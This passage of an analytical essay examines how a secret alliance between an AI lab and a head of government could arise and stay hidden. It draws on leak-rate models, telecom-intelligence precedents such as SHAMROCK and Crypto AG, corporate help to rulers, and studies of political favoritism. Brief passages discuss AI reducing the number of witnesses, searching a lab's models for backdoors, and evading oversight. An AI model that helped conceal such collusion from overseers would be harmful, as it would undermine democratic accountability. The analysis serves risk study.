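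To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed cases and assumed each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which involved up to 30,000 people over six years, gives 4.09 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives 4.20. The scandal over unreliable FBI forensic tests, which involved 500 people over six years, gives 245, about sixty times the PRISM figure. The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are rough. For instance, 30,000 was the agency's entire staff, and probably far fewer knew about PRISM. Grimes used the lowest rate to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

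As an illustration, these are the chances of exposure over ten years at the lowest and highest rates:

| People who know | At 4.09 leaks per million | At 245 leaks per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after the original paper, fixed an error that affects groups whose size changes. The original formula multiplied the current risk by all the time that had passed, so the chance that someone had already talked seemed to fall as conspirators died. The corrected version adds up the risk year by year, so the total can only rise. This does not affect the comparison in the table, because both groups stay the same size.

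The corrected formula is still flawed because it caps the average at one exposure a year, however many people know. Even a plot with millions of members would take about three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counts in weeks instead and gets 14 weeks for an imagined plot of more than three million people. The cap hardly matters for groups of 5,000 or fewer.

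The choice of cases matters much more. All three plots came to light, and a sample of exposed plots probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. If PRISM were one of ten similar programs and the other nine had stayed hidden for the same six years, the leak rate would be about a seventh of the one Grimes used. Grimes admits that this bias is possible but thinks the generous counts of participants more than make up for it, which nobody can check.

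Critics can also object that organizers may divide up the work so that few participants understand it. Grimes replies that this fails for supposed scientific hoaxes, because other scientists would check the claims. His reply works for vaccines but not for classified work, which few people are allowed to check. In an alliance between a lab and a president, the relevant N is the number of people who understand the agreement, which could be tiny even if thousands work on the contract.

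### Easier to hide, harder to trust

If AI did the work of 4,950 of those 5,000 people, the ten-year risk of exposure would fall from 18 percent to 0.2 percent at the lower leak rate. But AI capable of that would also increase what either partner could gain by betraying the other. The secrecy model leaves this out because it gives everyone the same small chance of leaking, however much they have to gain or fear. Either partner might expose the other to strike first or to make a deal with prosecutors. If only those two people knew, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing this every year, the same formula would give a 62 percent chance of exposure over ten years, more than three times the risk for 5,000 people at the lower leak rate.

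The partners could try to build trust as Boix and Svolik's dictators do, with regular meetings and shared information. The president could also send experts to search the lab's models for backdoors. Either step would create more witnesses or documents, and the experts best able to find a backdoor might also be the most likely to object to the arrangement.

The risk of exposure depends on how long the alliance has to last. On the same assumptions, two partners who need to work together for only six months face about a 5 percent chance of exposure. They could get through an election campaign with very little trust in each other, but governing together for a decade would take far more trust.

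## Secret cooperation between communications companies and intelligence agencies

Telegraph, telephone and internet companies have repeatedly given intelligence agencies secret access to their customers' messages. These arrangements are the closest well-documented precedents for a hidden partnership between an AI lab and a government. The companies controlled something the state wanted and could not easily get elsewhere, and most of the people responsible for overseeing the companies or the agencies did not know about the cooperation.

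Secret cooperation between communications companies and intelligence agencies in the United States goes back more than a century. From 1919 to 1929, a secret codebreaking office in New York, known as the Black Chamber, read foreign diplomats' telegrams. Its head, Herbert Yardley, told his publisher in 1931 that the presidents of Western Union and Postal Telegraph had agreed to supply the telegrams, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*. Those two companies carried almost all cable traffic in and out of the country. They apparently never stopped cooperating, and the office closed because a new secretary of state, Henry Stimson, thought it shameful.

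### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave US military intelligence access to international telegrams. The Army's wish to keep that access after the war led to Project SHAMROCK, which ran from August 1945 to May 1975. Most of what is known about it comes from the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry chaired by Frank Church, especially its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

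When the Army approached the companies, an official at ITT refused, while Western Union agreed unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The Army then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT agreed on the same condition as Western Union, and RCA's president was willing but also wanted to hear from the attorney general. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part because the Communications Act of 1934 barred anyone who handled a telegram from divulging its contents. Executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would report them. All three companies were taking part by October 9, although the committee found no record that the attorney general, Tom Clark, had given the assurance they wanted.

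The companies asked again in 1947 for assurance that they would not be prosecuted. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, promised this to ITT and RCA but warned that he could not bind his successors. Forrestal also tried to make the arrangement legal. A Senate committee approved an amendment in closed session in June 1948, but Forrestal's representative told the committee's chairman that the department did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. The companies obtained one more assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked for another.

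Both the companies and the National Security Agency (NSA), which took over the program in 1952, denied that the companies received money or favors. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, told a committee investigator the same. No evidence contradicts these denials, but there is little evidence because the companies decided at the outset to keep no documents (Church Committee, 1975).

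Very few people understood the whole arrangement. In 1946 the Army noted that only two or three people at Western Union and at RCA knew about it. Many NSA employees later knew it existed, but only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it. Tordella believed that no president after Truman had known about it.

Eventually even the companies' leaders did not know about the arrangement. According to NSA documents, a vice president of Western Union International found a microfilm machine in the company's transmission room in February 1968, and the president told his staff to find out whose it was. The courier who collected the film said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company continued to give the NSA all its messages bound for one foreign country until 1972.

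SHAMROCK's purpose changed over time. The Army had wanted foreign governments' telegrams, and at first its staff sorted the messages by hand. RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and within a year the NSA could search them by computer for names on its "watch lists". From 1967, those lists included Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. Near the end of the program, analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The NSA never told the companies that it was reading Americans' messages, and they never asked. Similarly, if an AI lab gave an agency access for one purpose, a technical upgrade could let the agency use that access for another without a new agreement or the lab's knowledge.

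The Church Committee learned of SHAMROCK in May 1975 through CIA records. The CIA had rented a Manhattan office, disguised as a television tape company, where the NSA could copy the tapes. CIA employees mentioned the office when their director ordered them to report possible abuses. The defense secretary ended the program that May. An NSA official told Snider that the inquiry was not really the reason, though the agency cited a growing risk of exposure. The NSA gave the committee a detailed account only after a leak to *The New York Times* in August.

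President Ford's administration objected to publication, particularly of the companies' names. Snider had also recommended leaving the names out because the companies had acted out of patriotism. The committee voted, largely along party lines, to include them. Months later the government found the Army's memos on the August 1945 negotiations in a file that a junior NSA employee had been keeping. It then found nine more documents in the National Archives, which revealed Forrestal's attempt to change the law. Snider considered the delay highly suspicious.

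A House subcommittee had more success by going to the companies first. President Ford claimed executive privilege, the right to withhold information from Congress, over records that private companies held. As the Committee on Government Operations recounts, current and former government employees refused to testify, but Western Union International handed over a list of NSA targets anyway. Secret partnerships are therefore more vulnerable to investigation than purely governmental programs, because investigators can seek evidence from either partner. Customers later sued the companies, but the Justice Department did not prosecute anyone.

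### FISA and the program after 2001

Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to get an order from a special court, which meets in secret, for most foreign-intelligence wiretapping inside the United States. A company that helped was safe from lawsuits if it had a court order or the attorney general's written certification that the law required none, but could be liable if it had neither. FISA thus gave company lawyers a specific document to ask for, which the telegraph companies' lawyers had lacked.

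Twenty-three years after the inquiry, Snider thought the reforms had worked. He believed that officials now put agreements in writing and that the NSA was especially careful with Americans' communications. He was by then the CIA's inspector general, so he was well informed but not detached.

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to bypass the FISA court. The agency began intercepting some international calls and emails without warrants and collecting Americans' phone and internet records in bulk. Some companies seem to have volunteered. According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, two contacted the agency after the September 11 attacks and asked how they could help. The report does not name them, but NSA documents published by *The New York Times* and ProPublica in 2015 describe AT&T as a major partner with an "extreme willingness to help". The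 NSA also paid companies for access. It budgeted $278 million for corporate partners in 2013, according to *The Washington Post*, though that money may only have covered the companies' costs.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that the companies had received letters assuring them that the president had authorized the program. All but one of the letters stated that the attorney general had found it lawful, and the other attributed that finding to the president's own lawyer. At first, only a few members of Congress and the presiding judge of the FISA court knew about the program.

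*The New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. The next month Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The documents described equipment in a San Francisco building that split the light in fiber-optic cables and sent a copy of the internet traffic to a locked room. Klein's evidence established that the splitters and the room existed, but he could not see what happened to the data inside the room, so his view that the NSA was collecting everything was an inference.

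The foundation sued AT&T. In July 2006 a judge let the case continue despite the government's claim of state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure could endanger national security. In 2008 Congress passed a law requiring courts to dismiss such lawsuits if the attorney general certified that a company had received written assurances like those described above, or had not helped. A judge could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certification. The courts dismissed dozens of cases, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2012.

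Forrestal had been unable to protect the telegraph companies beyond his own administration, but Congress could protect their successors permanently. Supporters of the law argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency, and that lawsuits would discourage others from helping. That is a reasonable defense of people who had a letter from the government and no way to test its claims. But the immunity also weakened the incentive FISA had created to insist on a court order, because a company could now hope to be forgiven for cooperating without one.

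FISA did not prevent the program, though it gave customers grounds to sue and government lawyers grounds to object. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the program's legality, and Bush agreed to changes. By early 2007 the government had brought the program under the FISA court's oversight. But the court was a weaker check than its founders probably intended. In 2006 it had secretly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which continued until Congress ended it in 2015.

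### PRISM and Yahoo

A temporary law in 2007 and then a 2008 law let the government order US internet companies to hand over foreigners' messages without a warrant for each person. The FISA court instead approves the general rules once a year. The NSA collects these messages through a program called PRISM. An analyst chooses, for example, the email address of somebody abroad, and the government sends it to the company, which must supply the messages to and from that address, including those sent by Americans.

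Yahoo refused its first orders in 2007 and argued in the FISA court that they violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It lost in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. The appeals court published a censored opinion in January 2009 that left out the company's name, and Yahoo could not tell its users about the case for years.

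Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed PRISM to the public in June 2013 by giving documents to journalists. Slides among the documents listed nine companies, starting with Microsoft in 2007. Early reports claimed that the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers. The companies denied this, and in 2014 a detailed account by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, supported their denial.

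This cooperation was compelled under a statute and reviewed by a judge, so it does not fit the definition of collusion. Until the court papers became public, however, outsiders could not tell a company that had fought the orders from one that had volunteered.

### Qwest

The telephone company Qwest is the main example of a refusal that may have led to punishment. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records, and a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, confirmed this the next day. The lawyer said Nacchio had refused from the fall of 2001 because the government offered no warrant or other legal authority, and that the requests continued until Nacchio left in June 2002.

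The punishment of Qwest is only an allegation, which Nacchio made in court papers released in October 2007. He claimed that Qwest lost a chance at NSA work worth hundreds of millions of dollars after he turned down a request at a meeting in February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. The published papers are too heavily redacted to show what the NSA had asked for.

Nacchio had a strong motive to say this. A jury had convicted him of insider trading, and his defense was that he expected secret government contracts when he sold his shares. Qwest also had serious accounting problems at the time, which could explain why an agency would choose another company. Qwest won a place on a large federal telecommunications contract in 2007, so any exclusion was neither complete nor permanent. His claim is plausible, but nobody outside the government could check it. The Pentagon's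 later dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, became public within days.

### Crypto AG

All these companies remained independent of the agencies they helped. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, ended up belonging to them.

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, had become rich by licensing a cipher machine to the US Army during the Second World War, and he was a friend of the American codebreaker William Friedman. In peacetime most countries used Hagelin's equipment. American codebreakers could read the messages it encrypted, but his next machine threatened to end that access. In 1950, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only machines the United States could break and let the CIA control sales of the secure ones. In return, Hagelin would receive $700,000 and a monthly consulting fee, and his son-in-law would get a US visa.

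Friedman's superiors rejected the plan because they did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin acted as though they had accepted it and kept sending the Americans details of his customers. An unwritten understanding developed, which the National Security Archive (2020) describes as the foundation for the company's later sale. It also involved pressure, because surplus wartime machines had ruined Hagelin's sales and American officials could always release more of them. Friendship, money and fear were all involved from the start, so it is hard to separate cooperation from coercion. Hagelin did not always comply, and in 1957 he covertly sold 347 of the new machines to countries on the forbidden list.

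In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss encryption firm Crypto AG in equal shares. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993, and the CIA became the sole owner the following year. Crypto AG sold a secure version of its products to a few countries and a weakened one to the rest. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* reports that the spying allegedly continued until at least 2018 and affected more than 100 countries.

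Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992 and held him for about nine months. After his release, the Swiss federal police tried to find out who owned the company, but gave up in 1995. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the fall of 1993 but told neither the defense minister nor parliament. It wanted to read the messages sent on the company's weakened machines for itself, and later did so with American consent. These findings come from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel).

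Within the Swiss service, only its successive heads and at most two other employees knew of the cooperation, according to passages translated in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). No defense minister learned of it until August 2019. When the GPDel asked specifically about cryptology in 2007 and 2009, officials did not mention the company. The cooperation escaped political control for nearly 26 years. The GPDel concluded that it had been legal but that hiding it from ministers was wrong.

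Journalists had come close to exposing the operation decades earlier. The BBC's *How NSA and GCHQ spied on the Cold War world* recounts that the historian James Bamford found references to a "Boris project" in Friedman's papers in the 1980s, and that the NSA locked the papers away. When *The Baltimore Sun* reported signs of contact with the NSA in 1995, the company called claims of a deal "pure invention". Conclusive proof came only in February 2020, after German, American and Swiss journalists obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation. The GPDel confirmed that the history was authentic, although some details about Switzerland were wrong. The record will probably never be complete, because between 2011 and 2014 Swiss intelligence destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign services, in breach of the rules.

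### Motives and exposure

| Case | Why the company cooperated | Time until exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Patriotism, by its own account; pressure not to be the only one refusing | 30 years | A CIA list of possible abuses, then Congress |
| Crypto AG after its sale | Intelligence agencies owned it | 50 years | Leaked CIA and German histories |
| AT&T after 2001 | Willingness to help, with payment and written assurances | 4 years | Journalists' sources, then a technician |
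| PRISM | Legal orders, backed by fines | 6 years | An NSA contractor |

A company would claim patriotic motives whether or not it had them. The SHAMROCK companies also wanted protection from prosecution, but they needed it only because they had agreed to help, so wanting it was different from seeking a reward. A retired RCA executive whom Snider questioned was unapologetic and said the Army's request had been reason enough. Officials may therefore not need to offer a company much to get its help, particularly after a war or an attack.

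People with access to the agencies' records exposed most of these arrangements, and no company's board or shareholders exposed any. Klein is the only company insider in the table. The two secrets that lasted longest were also ones that few people fully understood, as we would expect if leaks are more likely when more people know a secret. But four cases are too few to establish a trend, and they include only arrangements that somebody eventually revealed.

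The agencies became harder to oversee in most of these cases, but the companies gained little power. They gave agencies access to data or supplied equipment that made messages readable, and none sought to rule or to keep an official in office. SHAMROCK came closest to domestic politics when the NSA searched for activists' telegrams without the companies' knowledge. These cases are good evidence that a company and an agency can hide an exchange from ministers, legislators and customers for decades, but we can infer little from them about whether executives would knowingly help someone take power.

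Unlike the telegraph companies, an AI lab could also supply models that read every message an agency collects. A shortage of readers limited what the NSA could do with millions of telegrams. The NSA official who first briefed Snider said that, in practice, nobody read Americans' telegrams because analysts were too busy with foreign ones, although the watch lists meant that some were read.

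## Companies that helped rulers take or keep power

Some businesses have gone further than the telegraph companies and tried to influence who governed or how secure their hold on power was. German industrialists helped pay for Hitler's election campaign in 1933. ITT tried to stop Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. In South Africa, the consulting firm Bain & Company planned an overhaul of the tax authority with the man who was about to run it. It is easy to confuse a company's aims, its actions and their effects, especially when the outcome was terrible.

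### German industrialists and Hitler, 1933

On February 20, 1933, three weeks after becoming chancellor in a coalition government, Hitler met about 25 leading businessmen. Hermann Göring, the president of the Reichstag, had called the meeting. In his telegram to the arms and steel manufacturer Gustav Krupp, which is in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Göring said only that the chancellor would explain his policies.

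According to notes from Krupp's private files, Hitler told the industrialists that the vote due on March 5 would be "the last election" and that if it did not settle matters, "other means" would. Göring then asked for money. According to the same Nuernberg Military Tribunal records, he suggested that industrialists would find the sacrifice easier if they realized there would be no other election for ten years, and probably not for a hundred. Krupp thanked Hitler and said that business could flourish only in a politically strong and independent state. The banker Hjalmar Schacht proposed a fund of three million marks.

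Nobody at the meeting could have thought they were supporting ordinary democratic politics, because Hitler and Göring had told them otherwise. This counts against the innocent explanation, which is that businessmen who feared communism gave money to a governing coalition before an election. In support of that explanation, von Schnitzler (1945) recalled in *Georg von Schnitzler on Hitler's Appeal to Leading German Industrialists* that the fund was meant for both coalition parties in proportion to their strength.

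Von Schnitzler sat on the board of the chemical company IG Farben and gave this account under oath after the war, when he had good reason to play down his role. He said he had taken no part in the discussion and had reported it to the company's head, Carl Bosch, who shrugged. Bosch and one colleague handled all political payments in secret, so von Schnitzler never learned whether IG Farben had contributed, even though he was a board member and had attended the meeting. Bank records show that the company paid 400,000 marks.

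Schacht told interrogators in 1945 that he had collected three million marks and that the industrialists had divided the amount among themselves (Nuernberg Military Tribunal records). But the account had received slightly more than two million by mid-March, including over 350,000 after election day. The Nazi Party was short of money when the donations came. Joseph Goebbels, its propaganda chief, had been gloomy about this, and wrote in his diary that he started the campaign as soon as he heard about the money.

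Its effect on the result is much harder to estimate. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 33 percent in November 1932 to 44 percent, but the government had other advantages. After the Reichstag fire on February 27, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists, while Nazi stormtroopers served as auxiliary police. Hitler had already said he would not give up power if he lost. After the election, he still needed other parties' votes to pass the Enabling Act of March 23, which let his government make laws without parliament.

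Historians disagree about how willingly business helped. Henry Ashby Turner argued that the contributions were the first important ones from organized big business and were not entirely voluntary. Adam Tooze treats the meeting as a notorious example of business's willingness to help Hitler establish a dictatorship. The two views are partly compatible, because Turner was mainly concerned with how Hitler became chancellor and Tooze with what happened next. Individual donors had helped earlier. According to a note to the steel executive Ernst Poensgen's recollections, published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Fritz Thyssen and Emil Kirdorf gave Hitler millions, though historians dispute sums of that size.

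### ITT in Chile, 1970–73

ITT, one of the companies in SHAMROCK, controlled Chile's telephone company, which was among its biggest earners abroad, according to *ITT in Chile*. Salvador Allende, a Marxist running for president in 1970, intended to nationalize major industries. That July, ITT's chief executive, Harold Geneen, offered the CIA a substantial sum for Allende's conservative opponent. The CIA would not handle the money but advised ITT on how to deliver it. The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT* recounts how ITT secretly gave about $350,000 to Allende's opponents.

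Allende came first in September with about 36 percent of the vote, which left the final choice to Chile's Congress. Geneen then offered Washington up to $1 million from ITT for a plan to stop Congress from choosing Allende. He sent the offer through John McCone, an ITT director who had once run the CIA, and the agency turned it down. Later that month a CIA official, with the same aim, proposed that American companies put pressure on Chile's economy, for instance by delaying credit and spare parts. ITT's executives thought this would not work and turned it down.

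The columnist Jack Anderson published ITT's internal memos in March 1972, and the Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations investigated. Its report, *International Telephone and Telegraph Company and Chile, 1970-71* (1973), concluded that ITT had tried to draw the CIA into a secret effort to decide who became Chile's president. ITT executives had testified that the $1 million was for things like housing and farm aid. The senators did not believe them, and later evidence discredited much of what ITT's officials had said, according to The Harvard Crimson. In 1978, prosecutors charged two of those officials with lying to the Senate, but dropped both cases because trials might have exposed government secrets.

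ITT's intent is clear, but its money did not achieve it. Chile's Congress confirmed Allende in October 1970, and his government took over management of the telephone company in 1971.

Chile's armed forces carried out the coup of September 1973, and there is little reason to give ITT much of the responsibility for it. The Church Committee found that the CIA spent about $8 million on covert action in Chile between the 1970 election and the coup, more than twenty times what ITT had passed to Allende's opponents. ITT did send the White House a plan for economic pressure in October 1971, but the US government had been restricting Chile's credit since 1970. *Chile*, a collection of articles on the period, points out that Allende's own policies also seriously damaged investment and the country's finances. In November 1971 his government stopped paying most of its foreign debts.

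### Bain and the South African Revenue Service

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) had an international reputation as a well-run tax authority and also investigated smuggling and organized crime. Vittorio Massone, who ran Bain's South African office, began meeting President Jacob Zuma in August 2012. The State Capture Commission (2022), also known as the Zondo Commission, counted about 17 meetings in two years. Bain counted 12, according to Fin24's *5 key takeaways from Bain's statement on SARS*. Bain also paid 3.6 million rand a year to a company owned by two artists with political connections, which made them the second-highest paid of its 53 outside advisers worldwide.

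Through them, Massone met Tom Moyane, a former head of the prison service who hoped to run SARS. An inquiry led by the retired judge Robert Nugent reconstructed what followed, largely from Bain's own emails. According to its *Final Report* (Nugent, 2018), Massone told a colleague on April 4, 2014, after seeing Zuma, that SARS was a "go, right after the elections". In June, Bain's consultants showed Moyane a plan for his first hundred days, with a slide about identifying "individuals to neutralize". Zuma appointed him head of SARS in September.

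Nugent called the competition for the contract a sham. The Zondo Commission found that a Bain executive had drafted the request for proposals. Bain then offered a 50 percent discount on the first phase and won it for about 2.4 million rand. SARS gave Bain the next phase without competition, for about 164 million rand (roughly $12 million). Moyane had not told the finance minister about his earlier dealings with Bain, and Nugent doubted that the minister or the committees that assessed the bids would have approved the work if they had known.

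The chief operating officer left within weeks of Moyane's arrival, and at least five other senior officials had left by the following May. The restructuring displaced about 200 managers and broke up the units that investigated illicit trade. BusinessLive's *Jacob Zuma's role in Sars destruction exposed* (2018) put the resulting shortfall in tax revenue at 100 billion rand. The damage to the institution is well documented, but the revenue figure is less certain because tax revenue also depends on the economy. The same caution applies to the claim, made in Moyane's favor, that he was the first commissioner to collect a trillion rand. Pravin Gordhan, a former finance minister, told the State Capture Commission that growth and inflation would have brought SARS to that mark under any commissioner.

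Nugent called the episode a "premeditated offensive" but thought Moyane wanted control of SARS while Bain wanted to make money. The inquiry had no evidence that Bain's head office in Boston was complicit. The Zondo Commission went further and found that the private sector had "colluded with the Executive", including Zuma personally. It noted that SARS's work against organized crime made it a target for people engaged in state capture. That is a possible reason for Zuma to want a weaker SARS, but it is an inference, and no document in which he states his motive has come out.

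These events may have a more innocent explanation. The president had the legal power to choose the commissioner, and SARS had announced its own reorganization before Moyane arrived. Moyane denied driving anyone out. Bain & Company admits that it knew about the request for proposals in advance, exaggerated the need for change and ignored warnings. But it denies knowingly taking part in state capture, and says Massone misled both the firm and the inquiry. Its lawyers, Baker McKenzie, reported that they found no evidence of fraud, bribery or an attempt to undermine SARS.

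The local office probably understood what it was doing, because its consultants wrote the plan and knew who was getting the job. The rest of the firm is more likely to have been unaware. The Nugent inquiry asked prosecutors to consider a case over what had been hidden from the minister and the bid committees, and the Zondo inquiry recommended a criminal investigation of the contracts. Bain also says that neither inquiry recommended prosecuting it, but this is true only in a narrow sense.

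Neither inquiry was a criminal trial, and the Zondo Commission relied heavily on one witness, Athol Williams, who had advised Bain and resigned because he thought the firm was hiding information. Bain applied to cross-examine Williams but withdrew when the rules required it to give its own full version of events, and none of its partners or employees appeared before the commission, according to Daily Maverick (2023).

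Of these cases, Bain's is the closest to collusion. The exchange was concealed from the people entitled to stop it, and Moyane ended up with far fewer checks on him. Bain gained money and a way around competitive bidding, but little lasting power.

### Who controlled whom afterward

German industry profited from Hitler's government, which destroyed the trade unions and ordered huge quantities of arms. The share prices of firms connected to the party also rose. But industry did not control Hitler. In June 1933 Krupp helped set up a permanent fund for the party. Contributions were voluntary at first, but some companies later found them hard to refuse. The fund had raised about 700 million marks by 1945, more than three hundred times what the account for the February appeal had received. After Thyssen broke with Hitler and fled in 1939, the state confiscated his property and later imprisoned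 him. In 1942 the economics minister removed Poensgen as leader of the steel industry's official association.

Bain's influence over Moyane seems to have faded even faster. When the chief operating officer left in December 2014, a Bain partner who had worked on the plan wrote to Massone, "Now I am scared by Tom." By its own account, Bain kept working after it realized that the leaders of SARS had a different agenda. Zuma resigned in February 2018, and by the end of that year Bain had repaid its fees, nearly 217 million rand including interest. The government banned the firm from public contracts in 2022, and it closed its South African consultancy in 2025, as SAPeople's *Bain & Company closes its South African operations* (2025) reports. The people who did the work may have lost less, since several members of the SARS team soon moved to a rival, Boston Consulting Group, according to Marchant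 and Ntuli's *Unaccountable 00048* (2026).

ITT got much of what it wanted from Chile's generals when they agreed in 1974 to compensate it, though it had not put them in power and had no say in how they governed.

In Germany and South Africa, the companies were most useful before the ruler or his appointee was secure, which is when the theory of betrayal predicts they would be treated best. They could not take back their help once he was secure.

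### How far the cases carry over to AI

The state could have gotten what each of these companies offered from someone else. Other donors could have given Hitler money. The CIA had its own funds and did not need Geneen's. SARS invited five firms to bid, and Bain had hardly any experience with tax authorities, so its main attraction was probably its willingness to help. An AI lab with a model that nobody else can match would be in a stronger position, and could stay there longer, because an official who depends on the lab's models will want the next one too.

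Thyssen's case suggests that this advantage has limits. A ruler who controls the police can take a company's property, and could in principle seize a lab's models and computers. But for now, the ruler would also need the lab's researchers to keep improving those models, which gives the lab's leaders some protection. They would lose much of it if AI took over the researchers' work.

The rulers in these cases also needed far more people than an AI-assisted ruler might. Göring told the industrialists that stormtroopers would have to go into the cities and fight for "every single soul". The plan for SARS required replacing managers who objected with compliant ones. Many employees who stayed were too frightened to talk when Nugent's inquiry began, but once Zuma's successor dismissed Moyane, information came in readily. The inquiry heard 64 witnesses. If AI had been doing those employees' jobs,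 there would have been fewer people for Moyane to intimidate or for investigators to question.

An AI lab would not need advanced technology to win a contract the way Bain did. It could offer a cheap trial to a sympathetic official and then expand it without competition, arguing that changing suppliers would waste the work already done. Bain used that argument in 2016 to win a further extension. The lab could do this without sharing the official's aims or asking what they were.

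## Statistical studies of political connections, contracts and AI procurement

Economists try to measure how often companies profit from friends in power by comparing hundreds or thousands of companies, because individual cases such as Krupp, ITT and Bain can't show this. But companies with political connections also differ in other ways. They tend to be large, for instance, and a large company might win more contracts even without connections. The best studies therefore use events that changed a company's connections, or the value of those connections, without changing the company itself.

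### What investors thought a connection was worth

Hitler's appointment as chancellor on January 30, 1933 was an event of this kind, because the outcome was in doubt until the last few hours. In *Betting on Hitler*, Ferguson and Voth collected monthly share prices for 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a firm as connected if anyone on its management or supervisory board had given money to the Nazi Party or its leaders, or had helped them politically, for example by signing a petition for Hitler's appointment. The 115 connected firms accounted for more than half of the market's value.

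The two groups of firms did about equally well from November 1932 to January 1933. Over the next two months, the connected firms' shares rose by about 7 percent, while the others' barely rose. Ferguson and Voth estimate the advantage at 5 to 8 percent, depending on which other factors they adjusted for. A similar gap had opened in the summer of 1932, when the Nazis won their largest vote up to then, and partly closed after Hitler's talks about joining the government failed. The average effect implies a gain of about 86 million marks for IG Farben, more than two hundred times what the company gave to the February campaign fund.

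One rival explanation is rearmament, because firms in industries useful to the army were more likely to have Nazi ties and stood to profit from a bigger army with or without those ties. When Ferguson and Voth controlled for a broad group of arms-related industries, the advantage fell to 4.5 percent. They also estimated the advantage using the local Communist vote, since firms in Communist strongholds were more likely to have Nazi ties, and got 10 percent. This assumes that Communist strength affected share prices only through those ties, which is doubtful because employers in those strongholds may have gained the most from the new government's arrests of Communists.

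The study's main weakness is that share prices reflect only what investors expected. Ferguson and Voth do not establish how many connected firms eventually benefited, or how the party rewarded its supporters. Investors may have expected favors, or only that the party would leave its supporters alone.

### Favors in tariffs and contracts

Government decisions are more direct evidence than share prices. In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and importers could apply for exemptions product by product. The Office of the US Trade Representative, part of the executive branch, decided these applications alone. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, 14.6 percent of which succeeded. It compared the outcomes with donations made in the 2016 election cycle by the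 companies' political action committees, which pass on money from employees and other affiliates. Hardly anyone could have foreseen the tariffs during that cycle, so companies were not donating to get exemptions.

For a company with $10 billion in assets, Fotak and colleagues' estimates imply that donating roughly $60,000 more to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points, while donating about $17,500 more to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. Lobbying spending also seemed to help, but that result was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for differences between states. Overall, they estimate that political spending produced a net 94 of the 1,022 approvals.

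The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most revealing finding because giving money to the other party shouldn't make a company's case to officials any worse. It therefore counts against a common innocent explanation, that donors succeed because they get more meetings with officials and can explain their case better. Fotak and colleagues conclude that politicians and firms were trading favors. The evidence for favoritism is strong, but it can't distinguish officials who kept a bargain from officials who helped allies without being asked.

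Fotak and colleagues' claim that official criteria mattered most is hard to accept. They say the most important factor was one of those criteria, whether China considered the product strategically important, and that applications for such products were "virtually never approved". But judging by their own summary figures, nearly a quarter of those applications succeeded, compared with 9 percent of the rest. The main finding probably survives, because the estimates for donations are about the same with or without this factor.

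Fotak and colleagues also studied exemptions from separate tariffs on steel and aluminum. The Commerce Department handled these exemptions, the public could object to applications, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Neither donations nor lobbying had a detectable effect on approvals. This is consistent with the view that oversight prevents favoritism, but it isn't a clean test, because the department approved almost 89 percent of the applications in the sample, which left much less room for favoritism. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers also caution that their findings cover a single administration.

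A donor can also benefit after winning a contract. *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021) found that politically connected firms in the United States bid low and later renegotiate the price, deadlines and incentives in their favor. To separate the effect of influence from the quality of the firm, the study examined what happened around the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. A politician's death removes a firm's connection but leaves its staff and products unchanged. Resignations are weaker evidence, because a scandal that forces a politician out might also lead officials to scrutinize the firms connected to that politician.

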